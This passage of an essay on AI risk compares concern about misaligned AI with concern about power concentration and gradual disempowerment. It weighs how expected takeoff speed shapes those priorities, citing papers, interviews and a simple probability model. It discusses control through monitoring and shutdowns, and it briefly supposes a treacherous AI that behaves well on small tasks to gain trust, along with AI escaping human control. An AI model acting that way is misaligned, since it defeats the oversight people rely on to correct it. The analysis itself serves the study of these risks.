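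They also separate ability from power. People already use tools that far exceed human abilities, and people with AI can resist rivals who also have it. They expect companies to control AI much like other dangerous machinery, with monitoring, limited permissions and automatic shutdowns, even if nobody perfects its goals. They treat deception as an engineering problem, because a system has to do well on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. A treacherous AI would also do well on the minor tasks, so this reply works best if some early systems are clumsy enough at deception for people to notice.

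Their account of slow adoption fits hospitals better than AI research, where the people who build the tools are also the first to use them. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. The figure is self-reported, but a company that can adopt a tool this quickly doesn't have to wait for the rest of the economy.

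Narayanan and Kapoor worry about concentrated power, and they oppose restricting advanced AI to a few trusted organisations partly because this would make those organisations more powerful. Davidson's fear of coups overlaps with this concern, even though he expects AI research to speed up enormously and they expect slow change.

### Running the explanation in reverse

If people began to worry about power concentration and gradual disempowerment because they stopped expecting a fast takeoff, these worries should become less prominent when people start expecting one again.

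Some have moved that way. Christiano had already raised his probability of a fast takeoff. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that in September he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" and was joining the safety team of OpenAI's nonprofit. Kokotajlo had for some time expected a fast takeoff, as Christiano defines it. After OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, he wrote that recent progress made a fast takeoff look more likely.

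Christiano's announcement fits the explanation, because he now expects danger sooner and is working on loss of control. But he also worked on alignment when he was more confident of a slow takeoff, so his priority has hardly changed.

The clearest case against the explanation is GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published on 28 September 2026. Its many authors include Hinton, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They argued that automating AI research could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the thousands who now work on the most advanced systems. They warned that AI might escape human control, and that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead into a decisive one. Even the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke international conflict, they wrote, and an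 actual one could badly erode checks and balances within and between countries.

InfoCom's news report *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) says that Pachocki, Clark and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz signed in a personal capacity. It also says the group is unsure whether an intelligence explosion will happen, because hardware shortages, tasks that resist automation or diminishing returns could prevent it.

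The paper doesn't show how the authors would divide money or researchers between the risks, and a large group with different employers has an incentive to include everybody's concerns. Some authors are also poor test cases for how veterans' views changed. Hinton, for example, began speaking publicly about AI's dangers only in 2023. According to Fortune (2026), his warnings then centred on bad actors and the loss of human control, but by 2025 he was stressing that rich people would use AI to replace workers. His concerns broadened towards economic power while he still expected rapid progress.

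MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect very fast progress, but in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* they reject the "all or nothing" view, in which people either fail to align AI and lose everything or succeed and let it solve their other problems. They argue that some problems arise before superintelligence is available to help, and that some opportunities to act close early. Their list of problems includes new competitive pressures as well as power concentration. In *Keep The Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre warns that rapid disruption would probably put more power in a small number of hands than some nation states have.

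Gradual disempowerment is a better test of the explanation than power concentration, because it can happen without a single winner. Interest in gradual disempowerment did not fall either. Kulveit and colleagues published their paper on it in January 2025, and Drago and Laine published *The Intelligence Curse* in April, the same month as *AI 2027*. But the summary of the September paper mentions job losses and damage to checks and balances without treating a slow loss of human influence as a separate danger, so the explanation may work better for gradual disempowerment than for coups.

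Interviews give a more mixed picture. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 of the 182 researchers invited, held in August and September 2025. Twenty considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The abstract lists power concentration among the most frequent concerns, but according to the detailed results it appears in only six transcripts. Eighteen participants worried that automated research would amplify every other risk, and 17 worried that AI would advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. So most participants took fast progress seriously without raising power concentration, though one of the six who raised it feared that the first company to automate research would gain permanent control.

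Teaching materials give a small hint of what newcomers learn. *Unit 3* of BlueDot's AI safety course lists power concentration first under "Pathways to Harm", and assigns a summary of *AI 2027* and the report on coups as reading. Being listed first doesn't make it the highest priority. Comparing funders' calls for proposals and rankings of career paths year by year would be a stronger test, because they show where people want additional money and researchers to go. Publication counts can rise simply because the field is growing, even if power concentration's share of attention falls.

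### What divides people who agree about speed

A simple calculation shows why speed alone can't settle the order. Let $d$ be the chance that one actor or system gains a decisive advantage, $m$ the chance that the winning AI is misaligned, and $h$ the chance that people who control an obedient winner abuse it. Then

$$\frac{\text{risk from misalignment}}{\text{risk from human rule}} = \frac{d\,m}{d\,(1-m)\,h} = \frac{m}{(1-m)\,h}.$$

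If a faster takeoff makes a single winner more likely, the direct effect is to increase both dangers in the same proportion, which leaves their relative size unchanged.

Amadori and colleagues report that Yudkowsky puts the chance of extinction above 95%. If $m$ is 95%, misalignment is 19 times as large a risk as human tyranny, even if every human winner becomes a tyrant. If $m$ is 30% and $h$ is 40%, misalignment occurs in 30% of cases with a single winner and human tyranny in 28%. That is roughly Davidson's position if both outcomes are equally bad.

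The dominance doctrine depends on $h$ differing between countries. Suppose that $m$ is 10%, that your own government would abuse its power 10% of the time, and that a rival would do so 80% of the time. The future goes badly 19% of the time if your country wins and 82% of the time if the rival does. To someone with these estimates, winning the race looks far more important than alignment research, even if they expect exactly the takeoff that Yudkowsky expects. The gap between 19% and 82% comes entirely from trusting one government and distrusting the other, and a citizen of the rival country could reverse the two estimates.

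Speed can still affect the order indirectly. A faster takeoff leaves less time to test AI, which raises $m$, but it also leaves courts and parliaments less time to respond, which raises $h$. If a faster takeoff raised $m$ from 15% to 30% and $h$ from 15% to 40%, both risks would be far higher, but misalignment would still be the larger one, going from 1.18 to 1.07 times the risk of human rule.
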